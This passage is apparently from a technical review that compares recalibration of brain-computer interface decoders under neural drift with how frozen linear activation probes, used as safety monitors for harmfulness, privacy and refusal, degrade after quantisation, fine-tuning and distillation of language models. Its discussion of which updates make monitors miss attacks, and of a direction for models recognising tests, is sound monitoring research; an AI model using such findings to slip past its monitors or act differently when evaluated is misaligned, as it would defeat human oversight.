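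It is also unclear whether a permanent core of stable neurons exists. Driscoll's team found that a neuron that had been stable for two or more days was more likely to stay stable in the near future. Over longer periods, Rule and colleagues found that past reliability didn't guarantee future reliability, and no more than 1% of neurons stayed among the most informative tenth throughout. However, they could record only a small part of the area and don't rule out a stable group elsewhere in it. In *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift* (2026), Heiney, Józsa and colleagues look for what distinguishes the more stable neurons, starting with how closely a neuron's activity is tied to that of its neighbours.

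Several of these explanations of stable behaviour could be true of the same circuit. Telling them apart would require simultaneous recordings, in one animal, of a drifting population and the neurons that read it, which Micou and O'Leary call for. If the connections between the two stayed the same for months while behaviour held steady, the null space or excitability would have to account for most of the stability. If the connections changed in step with the drift, the brain would be recalibrating its readout, and researchers would next need to find the signal that guides the recalibration.

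## How brain-computer interfaces are recalibrated

An intracortical brain-computer interface uses electrodes implanted in the cortex to read what a person or animal intends to do. A common array has 96 electrodes. Software counts how often the voltage on each electrode crosses a threshold, typically in steps of 20 milliseconds, and a decoder turns the counts into cursor movements, the motion of a robotic arm or text. The simplest decoders compute weighted sums, as a linear probe does.

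Representational drift is only one reason these decoders go out of date. A decoder's input can also change while the brain's code stays the same. Electrodes shift in the tissue or malfunction, and nearby cells die, so a channel can end up recording different neurons. *Stabilizing brain-computer interfaces through alignment of latent dynamics* (Karpowicz, Ali and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the problem to such changes in which neurons are recorded.

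*Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* (Wilson, Stein and colleagues, 2025) measures how changes in neural signals affected cursor control in 73 sessions over five years with one man, T5, who has a spinal cord injury. One of the two kinds of change it distinguishes is a baseline shift, in which a channel's average activity moves but its preferred direction stays the same. This adds a constant push to the cursor. After one to two weeks, the median push was about 0.8 times the strongest signal T5 could give, enough to make control almost impossible. Re-estimating each channel's mean removes the push.

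The other change is in the channels' preferred directions, and updating the channels' means does not correct it. Two decoders fitted to different parts of the same session had weights about 41 degrees apart, compared with about 71 degrees for decoders fitted one to two weeks apart. In one example, an old decoder with corrected means predicted almost none of the variation in the intended movement (an R² of about zero), while a newly fitted one predicted 53% (an R² of 0.53). A monitor's scores can go wrong in the same two ways, through a constant shift or a rotation of the class direction.

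### Supervised recalibration

The standard recalibration method demands the most from the user. The user stops what they are doing and attempts movements or sentences prescribed by the system. Researchers then refit the decoder to the new recordings, using the prescribed movements or sentences as labels. *Few-shot Algorithms for Consistent Neural Decoding (FALCON) Benchmark*, by Karpowicz, Ye and colleagues, reports that many demonstrations have needed this daily or more often. For a robotic arm with seven controls, one calibration often takes several minutes.

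Recalibrating a decoder with labels works well. Wilson's team simulated two months of cursor use, with drift matched to T5's recordings. By day 60, a decoder fitted on the first day took 9.6 seconds on average to reach a target, while one recalibrated with labels took 1.5 seconds.

Besides taking time, fitting a new decoder each session may force users to learn again how the decoder behaves, as *From monkeys to humans* points out. One group saw this with a paralysed man who had electrodes on the surface of his brain. When the researchers restarted the decoder from scratch every day, he could take hours to master it and sometimes gave up, as Neuroscience News' *First ‘Plug and Play’ Brain Prosthesis Demoed in Paralyzed Person* reports. His control improved from day to day once they let the decoder carry on from the previous day's settings, with updates about every ten seconds so that his brain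 could keep up. Eventually he used the interface for 44 days without any retraining or decline in performance, according to Physics World.

A developer can also collect many labels at the start and train one decoder on months of sessions, so that the training data covers many kinds of change. The FALCON paper cites decoders of this type that controlled a cursor well for months. This approach still takes a lot of the user's time, and the decoders may eventually degrade.

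### Alignment to a reference day

Alignment transforms the decoder's input and leaves the decoder unchanged. It relies on correlations between neurons. When a hundred neurons are recorded during a simple movement, most of their joint activity lies along about ten directions, and the pattern of activity along those directions may persist even when the electrodes record different neurons.

In *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior* (2020), Gallego, Perich and colleagues recorded brain activity in six monkeys that reached for targets around a circle, over periods from about three weeks to two years. They reduced each day's recordings to 8 to 15 dimensions, depending on the brain area. Then they matched each day to an earlier one using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear transformations that make two sets of signals as correlated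 as possible. In one monkey's motor cortex, this raised the similarity between days from 38% to 93% of the similarity between two blocks of trials on the same day. After the matching, a decoder fitted on one day predicted hand movements on other days almost as well as decoders fitted on those days.

The method matches time points across days, so the researchers had to pair trials in which the monkey reached for the same target, which amounts to knowing the labels. Gallego's team also worried that the method was flexible enough to make unstable activity look stable. When they distorted the recordings nonlinearly, the alignment got worse, which is evidence that the method can't make just any activity look stable. But they concede that it would hide any linear change in the brain's own activity. The monkeys were also repeating one well-practised movement, and all the decoding was done afterwards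 on stored recordings. *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable* (Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2024) applied the same analysis to two people who imagined reaching, over 1,106 and 871 days.

*Stabilization of a brain-computer interface via the alignment of low-dimensional spaces* (Degenhart, Bishop and colleagues, 2020) describes a stabiliser that removes the need for matched trials. It summarises each day's recordings by factor analysis, which estimates a few shared signals behind the activity of many channels. It then rotates the new day's signals to match the reference day's. In tests with monkeys controlling a cursor in real time, the stabiliser restored proficient control after severe and abrupt disturbances to the recordings, and it sometimes beat supervised recalibration.

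The rotation can only be found if some channels have not changed, and it cannot correct nonlinear changes, as *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* notes. If activity for different movement directions forms a symmetrical ring, many rotations fit equally well, and most of them send the cursor the wrong way. The stabiliser also failed on handwriting, which involves more dimensions than moving a cursor. In T5's recordings, the word error rate was 23% with the stabiliser, the same as without recalibration.

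### Alignment of learned dynamics

NoMAD, the method of Karpowicz, Ali and their team, adds information about how activity unfolds over time. On the reference day, the researchers train a recurrent neural network to reproduce the recorded spikes and the movement, and fit a decoder to the network's internal states. On a later day they freeze the recurrent network and the decoder and train a small network in front of them, along with the layers that link the frozen network to the recordings. This training needs no labels and has two objectives:

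- the internal states should have the same mean and covariance as on the reference day
- the firing rates that the network predicts should fit the new day's spikes.

The team tested NoMAD on stored recordings from one monkey that pressed against a handle with its wrist (20 sessions over 95 days) and another that made reaching movements (12 sessions over 38 days). They used each session in turn as the reference for all the others. They compared NoMAD with Degenhart's method, which they called Aligned FA, and with ADAN, which trains one network to transform the new day's data so that a second network cannot distinguish it from the old day's. They counted a negative R² as a failure.

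| Task and method | Median R², same day | Median R², other days | Half-life | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist force: no alignment | 0.84 | 0.14 within 5 days, then negative | – | 223 of 380 |
| Wrist force: Aligned FA | 0.75 | 0.59 | 45 days | 51 |
| Wrist force: ADAN | 0.92 | 0.65 | 77 days | 0 |
| Wrist force: NoMAD | 0.97 | 0.91 | 209 days | 0 |
| Reaching: no alignment | 0.83 | 0.02 within 5 days, then mostly negative | – | 78 of 132 |
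| Reaching: Aligned FA | 0.68 | 0.17 | 1 day | 53 |
| Reaching: ADAN | 0.74 | 0.29 | 7 days | 15 |
| Reaching: NoMAD | 0.92 | 0.78 | 58 days | 0 |

Some of NoMAD's lead comes from better decoding on the reference day, but its performance also declined the least afterwards. On the reaching task, it kept about 85% of its same-day R², compared with 39% for ADAN and 25% for Aligned FA. The half-lives are estimates from a fitted decay curve, and both of NoMAD's are longer than the period its recordings covered. Neither monkey used NoMAD to control anything.

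The method depends on a stable relationship between the network's states and the movement. The FALCON team warn that a change in the user's posture or strategy may break that relationship. An aligner that only compares neural activity could not detect the resulting error, because the activity could match the reference day's perfectly while corresponding to a different movement.

### Training on the system's own corrected output

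A decoder can be retrained on its own output if something else can correct the mistakes. *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Fan, Hahn et al., 2023) used language models to do this for handwriting. The participant, T5, copied sentences by attempting to write them letter by letter. A recurrent network turned his neural activity into probabilities for each character, and two language models selected the most plausible sentence. The system then retrained the network on the assumption that he had written that sentence, which took about nine seconds. Each round included older data to keep the network from overfitting to a few new sentences.

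Over 15 sessions in 403 days, the average word error rate was 6% with this recalibration and 27% with a frozen decoder. Recalibrating on about ten sentences recovered most of the lost accuracy. In a later analysis of the stored data, the error rate was 3.7% when recalibration used the system's own labels and 2.1% when it used the true sentences, so the lack of real labels made a fairly small difference.

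The language models' corrections were essential. When Fan's team retrained the network on its own uncorrected output, its character error rate was 19%, compared with 5% for the full method. When they retrained it on true sentences with increasing amounts of error added, its error rate rose almost in proportion. Training too long on imperfect labels also raised the error rate, because the network began to fit the mistakes. The method therefore needs a decoder that is still mostly right when recalibration begins. The decoder did recover after breaks of weeks between sessions, but only T5 has tested the method, and he was copying sentences from a screen. The language models might make more mistakes with unusual names or private abbreviations.

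For cursor control, Wilson's team infer where the user was trying to go. They divide the screen into a grid, usually 20 by 20, and treat the target's grid square H_t at each moment t as a hidden state. The observation O_t is the cursor's position and decoded velocity. The model, a hidden Markov model, assigns a whole sequence the probability

P(H, O) = P(H_1) · Π P(H_t | H_{t−1}) · Π P(O_t | H_t)

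The second factor describes how often targets move, and the third describes how the cursor tends to behave when the user aims at a given square. A standard algorithm finds the most probable sequence of targets. The team then retrains the decoder on these targets, giving more weight to moments when the model is more certain.

T5 used the method for a month without supervised retraining. The method consistently beat both Degenhart's stabiliser and a fixed decoder with corrected means, and its advantage was largest when T5's neural activity differed most from the first day. The stabiliser often did no better than the fixed decoder. On day 28 the fixed decoder partly recovered, apparently because T5's activity had moved back towards its original pattern, so neural activity does not always keep drifting further from where it started.

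An older method, retrospective target inference, waits until the user selects something, then labels the earlier neural activity by assuming they had been heading there. It produces few labels when it is most needed. In simulations with weak neural signals, the user hit few targets, so the method had few selections to learn from.

### One reference day or a chain of small steps

Wilson's team found that every method, including their own, the stabiliser and ADAN, failed when it had to recalibrate across a large gap in a single step. Recovery seemed impossible once the decoding directions had turned by about 90 degrees. They therefore simulated recalibrating each day from the day before. After 60 days, their own method took 1.5 seconds per target, no worse than supervised recalibration. The stabiliser, recalibrated daily in the same way, took about twice as long and sometimes lost control altogether.

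A chain of alignments accumulates errors because each daily map builds on the last. In a plane, if each map has an independent error of about 5 degrees, the total error after 60 maps is typically 5 × √60, or about 39 degrees. Giving the stabiliser more data made the error grow more slowly but never removed the error that had already accumulated.

Self-labelling could remove it because the user corrects the cursor's errors. When the cursor veers off, the user sees this and steers it back, and as long as some control remains, the cursor eventually reaches the target. Its path then shows which target the user intended, even though the decoder is wrong. In stored recordings, the user was not responding to the decoder under test, which is why the same method failed on them when the gap between sessions was long.

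Karpowicz and colleagues prefer a single reference day for NoMAD. In their monkey recordings, chaining made the factor-analysis method less accurate and more variable. The two findings are compatible if the right choice depends on how far the activity has moved. Wilson's team suspect that human recordings are less stable than monkey ones, and within two weeks T5's decoding directions had rotated most of the way to a right angle from where they started.

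Comparing methods across studies is difficult because each team has used its own recordings and measures. FALCON is meant to fix this by providing five sets of recordings, including ones from monkeys grasping objects, a person attempting handwriting and a singing zebra finch. Developers get full data from the early sessions and a little from later ones, then submit a decoder to be run on hidden recordings. *NeuroLens* (2026) uses the monkey finger-movement set, in which three of the test days fall three to four weeks after the last training day. The unsupervised version of NeuroLens rescales every channel by the mean and spread of the new session, which is the same operation as restandardising a probe's inputs.

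FALCON replays recordings, so users can't correct the decoder's mistakes. If Wilson's explanation is right, methods that learn from those corrections will score too low on the benchmark. Operators also need to know when to recalibrate. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* (Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure change in the recordings without labels. The measure tracked cursor performance in two people who used fixed decoders over 142 and 28 days.

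### Which lessons apply to activation monitors

None of these studies discusses monitors that read a language model's activations. The comparison is an analogy, so any conclusion drawn from it is a hypothesis until someone tests it on a monitor.

The largest difference between implants and monitors is how hard it is to get new labelled data. A brain cannot be rerun on last month's input, so the user of an implant has to stop what they are doing to produce new data. The developer of a monitor can run stored prompts through the updated model and reuse the old labels, provided that the labels describe the prompts and not the old model's answers. Refitting is therefore the most burdensome option for a person with an implant, but for a monitor it may take little more than computing time, at least if the developer still has the labelled prompts.

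Stored text also makes alignment easier. Gallego's team needed trained animals repeating a movement to get matching data from two days, while Degenhart's and Karpowicz's methods don't need matched data because they compare whole distributions. Running both checkpoints on the same anchors pairs every old activation with a new one, which removes the ambiguity that symmetry creates. However, excessive flexibility is a more serious concern here. A linear map between activations with 4,096 coordinates has nearly 17 million free parameters, compared with a hundred for a map between ten-dimensional signals. With few anchors, such a map could fit them perfectly and still fail on other text.

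Since a deployed model's weights normally stay fixed between updates, a developer can check the monitor once per update rather than continuously. A developer who keeps the checkpoint the probe was fitted on can also map each new model directly back to it, which avoids the error that builds up over a chain of mappings. Wilson's results suggest that direct mapping will stop working once the total change is large enough, and refitting the probe is then safer.

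Two findings about recalibration seem likely to apply to activation monitors. Correcting the means of the recorded signals takes little computation and fixed a large part of the problem in participant T5, so it makes sense to try the same correction on a monitor before anything more elaborate. Much of the remaining change may be linear, since Fan's team got a character error rate of 7% by retraining only the linear layer at the decoder's input, compared with 5% by retraining the whole decoder. However, both findings come from recordings in which electrodes had moved, and there is no reason to expect fine-tuning to alter activations in the same way.

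Pun's result is a weaker guide because a general measure of change also includes the many changes in activations that don't affect a linear probe's output.

Self-labelling in its simple form does not carry over to activation monitors. Fan's decoder got most words right, and the language models caught many of the mistakes. In the earlier example of a million daily requests with a hundred attacks among them, only 75 of the monitor's roughly 10,000 alarms are correct. If a probe were retrained on its own alarms, more than 99% of the examples labelled harmful would be harmless. A second classifier could remove most of the false alarms, as the language models did for handwriting. But the 25 missed attacks would never reach it unless the operator also sent it a sample of the requests that had raised no alarm, and a random sample of 10,000 would contain one of them about a quarter of the time.

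Activation monitors also lack the help that a brain-computer interface gets from its user. T5 steered back towards the target whenever the decoder made an error, and the man with surface electrodes learned to produce signals that his decoder could read. People who send harmful requests have the opposite incentive, and will use anything they learn about how a monitor behaves to avoid triggering an alarm.

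## Which model updates degrade an unchanged monitor

If an update makes a frozen probe worse at ranking harmful inputs above benign ones, a new threshold cannot fully restore it. Researchers check for this by comparing the probe's AUROC before and after the update. The largest such benchmark found that fine-tuning often worsens the ranking and quantisation almost never does. Two later studies of more extensive updates, such as turning a base model into a chat model, found almost no damage to the ranking.

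### Quantisation against fine-tuning

Duan started from two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with roughly two and seven billion parameters. For each model he trained linear probes to detect four properties:

- Harmfulness: whether a prompt is harmful, according to the labels in WildGuardMix, a public dataset.
- Privacy: whether a text contains personal information.
- Refusal: whether a prompt is one that a model should refuse. The prompts come from XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones with the same alarming words in both, such as "kill" in a question about a computer process and in one about a person.
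- High stakes: whether a situation is high-stakes or low-stakes, in synthetic prompts on matched topics.

Each monitor had at most 1,000 examples, 70% of them for training. Duan fitted five probes at each of six layers, training each probe on a different random sample of the training examples, and then froze them.

Duan applied twelve updates, five of which were forms of quantisation. Three were LoRA fine-tunes, one on general instructions, one on safety and one on rewriting text to remove personal information. Three more were the same fine-tunes merged into the weights, and the last was a QLoRA fine-tune on safety. He tested 2,520 of the 2,880 combinations of probe and update, because three of the quantised formats were available only for Qwen. Every probe started with an AUROC of 0.75 or higher. He counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop, and a probe that ended below 0.70 as unusable.

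| Update | Tests | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

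The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning persisted when Duan varied the cut-off for a big drop from 0.03 to 0.07. At every setting, fewer than 7% of the quantised tests crossed it, compared with more than 35% for each kind of fine-tuning. Nearly the same probes failed whether or not the adapter was merged, so the damage comes from the change in the weights and not from how the operator serves them. Duan suggests that quantisation rarely harms probes because it is designed to reproduce the original model's outputs, which tends to preserve the activations too, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint.

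The fine-tuning results are less firm than they look, because all 1,680 tests on fine-tuned models come from eight trained adapters, four per model, with many probes applied to each. Duan retrained the safety adapter with three random seeds, and the median changes differed by at most 0.024. This rules out a single freak run, but a difference of 0.024 is large compared with a typical loss of 0.037.

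The comparison between LoRA and QLoRA is also uneven, because the QLoRA figure covers only safety tuning while the LoRA figure averages over three kinds of training data. Some of QLoRA's extra damage may therefore come from the data rather than from training on a quantised model, which is the cause Duan proposes.

### Fragile and stable monitors

The property a probe detected mattered about as much as the update. The last column of this table is an estimate from Duan's totals. Quantised models account for a third of the tests but only 16 of the 768 big drops, so the rates after fine-tuning alone are higher than Duan's overall rates.

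| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change | Big drops, all updates | Big drops, fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 82–86% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 50–54% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 28–31% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 8–12% |

The monitors that started with the lowest AUROC lost the most. Part of this comes from the scale itself, because AUROC changes slowly near 1. If the scores of both classes are normal with the same spread, the distance between the class means, in units of that spread, is

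d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

An update that removes 20% of this distance lowers a probe that starts at 0.993 to 0.975, and one that starts at 0.848 to 0.794. Only the second is a big drop by Duan's definition. Converting Duan's medians in this way shows that probes lose about 8% of their separation for refusal, 12% for both high stakes and harmfulness, and 31% for privacy. These figures are rough because the median starting value and the median change may come from different probes. They suggest that the scale explains most of the gap between harmfulness and high stakes, but that privacy probes really are more fragile.

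A small fall in AUROC can also come with a larger drop in detection at the low false-positive rates that operators use. The high-stakes monitor's median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of positive examples it caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 12 percentage points. For the harmfulness monitor, that share fell by 10 points.

Duan gives two possible reasons why privacy probes are fragile. First, whether a text contains an actual phone number or address is a fine detail, and the model may represent it along directions in which activations vary little, so fine-tuning easily shifts the representation. No experiment in the study tests this explanation. Second, two of the seven fine-tuned conditions trained the model to handle personal information differently, so their training data overlapped with what the probes monitor.

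Overlap between the fine-tuning data and what a probe detects can explain only some of the privacy-probe failures Duan reports. Of the 420 privacy tests on fine-tuned models, at least 344 showed a big drop in probe performance, but only 120 followed privacy tuning. Even if all 120 showed a big drop, at least 224 of the other 300 tests, or about three-quarters, must have shown one after fine-tuning on general instructions or safety.

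Refusal probes held up well even though several of the updates trained the model on refusals, which is also evidence against the overlap explanation. Only harmfulness probes fit that explanation, since they lost AUROC mainly after safety tuning and only 0.017 after privacy tuning, in a smaller set of tests that Duan ran for his work on repairs.

### Distilled and instruction-tuned successors

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studied much heavier updates. Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models to separate safe XSTest prompts from unsafe ones. He then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the developer's own instruction-tuned chat model, and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

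Tsatsos sorted XSTest's 18 types of prompt into eight groups, keeping safe and unsafe prompts with the same alarming words together. He trained the probe on seven groups, tested it on the eighth, and repeated this for every group, so he always tested it on types of prompt that were not in its training data.

He also measured how far the safety direction had rotated in each successor. This direction runs from the mean activation of the safe prompts to the mean activation of the unsafe ones.

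| Base model | AUROC before | Distilled: rotation | Distilled: change in AUROC | Chat model: rotation | Chat model: change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

The largest loss was 0.011, a small fraction of Duan's typical loss after LoRA. The angle did not predict the change. With only 450 prompts, the results don't rule out somewhat larger losses. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval extends to −0.045, and Tsatsos says the true uncertainty is wider because the eight training sets overlap.

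Tsatsos found similar results on a second test set of 1,974 prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark that mixes toxic requests with benign ones that sound harmful. AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053, although the probes' initial AUROC was lower than on the first set, at 0.67 to 0.84.

### Why the loss was smaller than the angle suggests

If each class of activations has equal variance in every direction, as in the earlier example, a frozen probe retains a fraction cos θ of the available separation after a rotation by θ. For the distilled models, that fraction is between 82% and 86%.

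Even this loss would have been modest. On its own, a rotation of 30 to 35 degrees keeps 82–86% of the separation. For a probe that starts at an AUROC of 0.90, that would give an AUROC of 0.853–0.865, a decline slightly too small to meet Duan's definition of a big drop.

The actual loss was smaller for two reasons. First, the successors were easier to classify, and the frozen probe got some of the benefit. A probe refit on each of the eight scored 0.003 to 0.052 higher than the original probe had scored on the base model. Second, on the distilled models, the frozen probe kept a larger fraction of the new separation than cos θ: 98%, 88%, 92% and 95%, in the order of the table.

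The second effect is possible because real activation clouds are not round. Take two directions, with the activations in each class having a standard deviation of 1 along the first and 3 along the second. In the base model the class means are 3 apart along the first direction, so the probe uses only that one. In the successor the line between the means has turned by 30 degrees towards the second direction, while the spread of each class has stayed the same. The means are now 2.6 apart along the first direction and 1.5 along the second. The frozen probe gets a separation of 2.6. The best possible new probe gets

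√(2.6² + (1.5/3)²) ≈ 2.65

since the second direction is so noisy that it adds almost nothing. The frozen probe has kept 98% of the available separation, although cos 30° is only 87%. An earlier example in which a 30-degree turn cut AUROC from 0.98 to 0.86 assumed the opposite, that the spread turned along with the means and brought extra noise into the probe's scores.

Tsatsos gives a similar explanation, that part of the rotation lies in directions perpendicular to w. He calls the pattern exploratory. The evidence is thin because it comes from four model families (p = 0.035) and the instruction-tuned models did not show the pattern.

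### Control directions

To test whether a 30-degree rotation meant that distillation had specifically altered how the model represents harm, Tsatsos built 38 control directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from every possible split of the eight prompt groups into two sets of four. The other three came from labeling prompts by whether they were longer than the median, whether they began with "How", and whether they had a capital letter in any word after the first.

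Under distillation these directions rotated about as far as the safety direction did. In three families the safety direction rotated slightly further than all 35 group splits, and in the fourth slightly less, with differences in cosine of about 0.01. The direction for prompt length rotated further than the safety direction in every family. Distillation therefore seems to have rearranged the activations generally, not just the safety direction.

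The controls don't show whether other kinds of training specifically affect a monitored property. Shire and Kim's safety fine-tunes probably did, because they moved benign activations along the probe's direction more than general fine-tuning did.

### When in training the directions move

The OLMo 3 family of open models was released with checkpoints from throughout training, so researchers can see when a direction changes. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied the direction that separates prompts that look like tests from those that look like ordinary use. They computed it from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in wording, such as whether the model was talking to "a real user" or "an AI evaluator".

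The cosine between this direction in the base model and in the later checkpoints was 0.72 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 for the 32-billion-parameter model, or angles of about 44 and 34 degrees. Among the checkpoints taken after supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reasoning training, the cosine was at least 0.998, an angle of less than 4 degrees. Nearly all the movement therefore happened during supervised fine-tuning. Heidari and colleagues did not test a probe from one stage on the next, so they did not measure how this movement affects a monitor. Their angles are not directly comparable with Tsatsos's, because he rescaled the coordinates first. Without rescaling, a few very large coordinates dominate the cosine, and his values for a single model ranged from 0.63 to 0.99.

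Maruyama and Pace found the same boundary in an exploratory study of harmfulness directions at 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. The directions fell into three groups by similarity: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining, and post-training. They changed especially sharply at supervised fine-tuning. Maruyama and Pace also tested each direction on other checkpoints. Directions from the first 10,000 steps of pretraining worked on checkpoints up to post-training, then degraded, while those from about 80,000 steps onwards worked on both later pretraining checkpoints and post-trained ones.

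That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test was too easy. The same kind of probe reached an AUROC above 0.9 on a randomly initialised model, which has learned nothing about harm, apparently because harmful and harmless prompts used different words. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts, AUROC at the early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. If a probe relies on vocabulary, its accuracy after an update doesn't show that the model's representation of harm survived.

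A probe can still work well after supervised fine-tuning causes a large change in direction. Shire and Kim tested unchanged harmfulness probes through the post-training of OLMo 2, and AUROC rose from 0.973 to 0.976 after supervised fine-tuning. It changed by less than 0.001 at each of the four later steps they tested in OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, another open model. They also describe an anonymous submission on OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3-4B that found frozen probes did worse than refit ones, with most of the gap appearing after supervised fine-tuning.

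Reinforcement learning is the least tested update. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested public checkpoints trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had a cosine of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, and AUROC changed by at most 0.002. The distilled models' activations had average cosines of 0.79 to 0.96. Tsatsos left the reinforcement-learning checkpoints out of his main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe survives change. The result may not hold for models trained more heavily with reinforcement learning.

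Further training can also degrade some probe designs more than others on the same model. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether OLMo 3 7B would answer a question correctly. One probe, a small neural network that takes in activations from every layer, was fitted at 200,000 steps of pretraining. Its AUROC was 0.76 there and 0.75 at the last pretraining checkpoint. The other design used LoRA matrices trained on top of the model's own weights, and its AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.57. Liu and colleagues argue that such matrices fit one set of weights and become outdated as those weights change.

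### Simulated noise

The most alarming result comes from a simulation by Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a linear classifier to detect toxic comments from the activations of small Qwen models. To simulate model updates, they normalized each activation to length 1, added noise and normalized it again. With noise of magnitude σ = 0.02, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50. They describe this as a drift of about 1 degree and conclude that developers must retrain such classifiers at every update.

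For the main form of noise, the figure of 1 degree is wrong. By their formula, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. The activations have 896 coordinates, so the noise vector has a length of about

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

against an activation of length 1. That turns the activation by about 31 degrees. Put another way, a typical coordinate of the activation is about 0.033, and the noise added to it is 60% as large.

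Sahoo's team also tested two other kinds of drift, for which σ = 0.02 does mean 1 or 2 degrees. One was a rotation, and the other added the same vector to every activation. They report that adding the vector also brought AUROC down to about chance at the largest magnitudes. That is hard to reconcile with their formula, because adding one vector to every activation shifts all the scores almost equally, which should leave AUROC nearly unchanged.

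Even at 31 degrees, the simulation poorly represents a real update. In Tsatsos's distilled models, individual activations moved by about 16 to 38 degrees on average, yet the probes performed almost as well as before. The simulation adds independent noise for each text, which mixes harmful and benign activations together. A real update applies the same new weights to every text and tends to move the activations of similar texts in similar ways. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their noise may not reflect how real updates move activations.

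Adding noise to the weights harmed a probe much less. Liu and colleagues added random noise to every parameter of an OLMo 3 checkpoint, with a standard deviation of 20% of the parameter's typical size. The model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 50% to 29%, but the AUROC of their probe fell only from 0.79 to 0.76. That probe is non-linear and combines many layers, so a linear probe on one layer might do worse.

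Sahoo's team found that when the classifier's accuracy had dropped to about 52%, its average confidence was still 0.73, down from 0.85. An operator who watched only the classifier's confidence could miss a collapse in accuracy.

### Why the studies disagree

Shire and Kim agree with Tsatsos on ranking. They tested 16 public updates, including base models turned into chat models, new versions and single stages of post-training. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 at the layer they had selected for the probe. The three main studies differ in many ways at once.

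| | Duan | Tsatsos | Shire and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | Quantisation, LoRA, QLoRA | Distillation, instruction tuning | Public releases and post-training stages |
| Tokens | Final token of the chat-formatted prompt | Average of the last 8 tokens | Average of all prompt tokens |
| Layer | Six fixed layers | Best layer on training data | Best layer on the old model |
| Training prompts per probe | At most 595 | About 400 | 3,200 |
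| AUROC before the update | 0.85–0.99 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.91–0.99 |
| Fall in AUROC | Median 0.037 after LoRA | At most 0.011 | At most 0.006 |

**The monitored property** explains some of the disagreement. Tsatsos used XSTest, as did Duan for his refusal monitor, which was his most stable, and their results on that dataset nearly agree. Almost half of Duan's big drops came from privacy probes, which neither Tsatsos nor Shire and Kim tested. Shire and Kim also mention work by Das and Fioretto on privacy guardrails, in which probes lost accuracy at most layers when moved from Qwen2.5-7B to its chat version. For the same update, Shire and Kim's harmfulness probe gained 0.004 in AUROC. The comparison is imperfect because accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on a threshold.

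The property being monitored cannot fully explain the difference in results. Duan's harmfulness probes used WildGuardMix, and at least half of them had a big drop after fine-tuning. Shire and Kim used the same dataset for many of their tests and saw no big drops. They report that Bakker and Louizos also found drops when using XSTest with Qwen2.5 models, where AUROC fell by an average of 5.1 to 9.7 points after LoRA fine-tuning.

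**The kind of fine-tuning** may explain which updates degrade a monitor, since the large falls in AUROC come from small LoRA runs. Bakker and Louizos trained on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. Shire and Kim have some evidence that so little training can do more damage than a developer's full post-training. On one Mistral model, the official chat version lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.006. Nine LoRA runs on the same model lowered it by a median of 0.009, and the largest drop, 0.047, came after 25 steps of training. In all three of their training datasets, benign activations had moved further after 25 steps than after 400.

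These results come from a single base model, and the worst run had trained on some of the test prompts. The median is still only a quarter of Duan's. Shire and Kim call the difference unexplained because their records don't separate the effects of model, data, task and amount of training.

**Token position** could matter too, though no study has varied it alone. Duan's probes use the final token of the formatted prompt, just before the model starts its answer. Fine-tuning mostly changes answers, so it may change activations there more than elsewhere, and averaging over many tokens could dilute the effect. Two results fit this explanation. In a small check on 12 cases, Duan's probes lost 0.082 when they used the model's response and 0.030 when they used the prompt. When Shire and Kim switched from averaging to the last position, the change in AUROC for one update reached −0.048. However, they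 also chose a new layer and regularisation strength for that run, and the update changed the prompt format.

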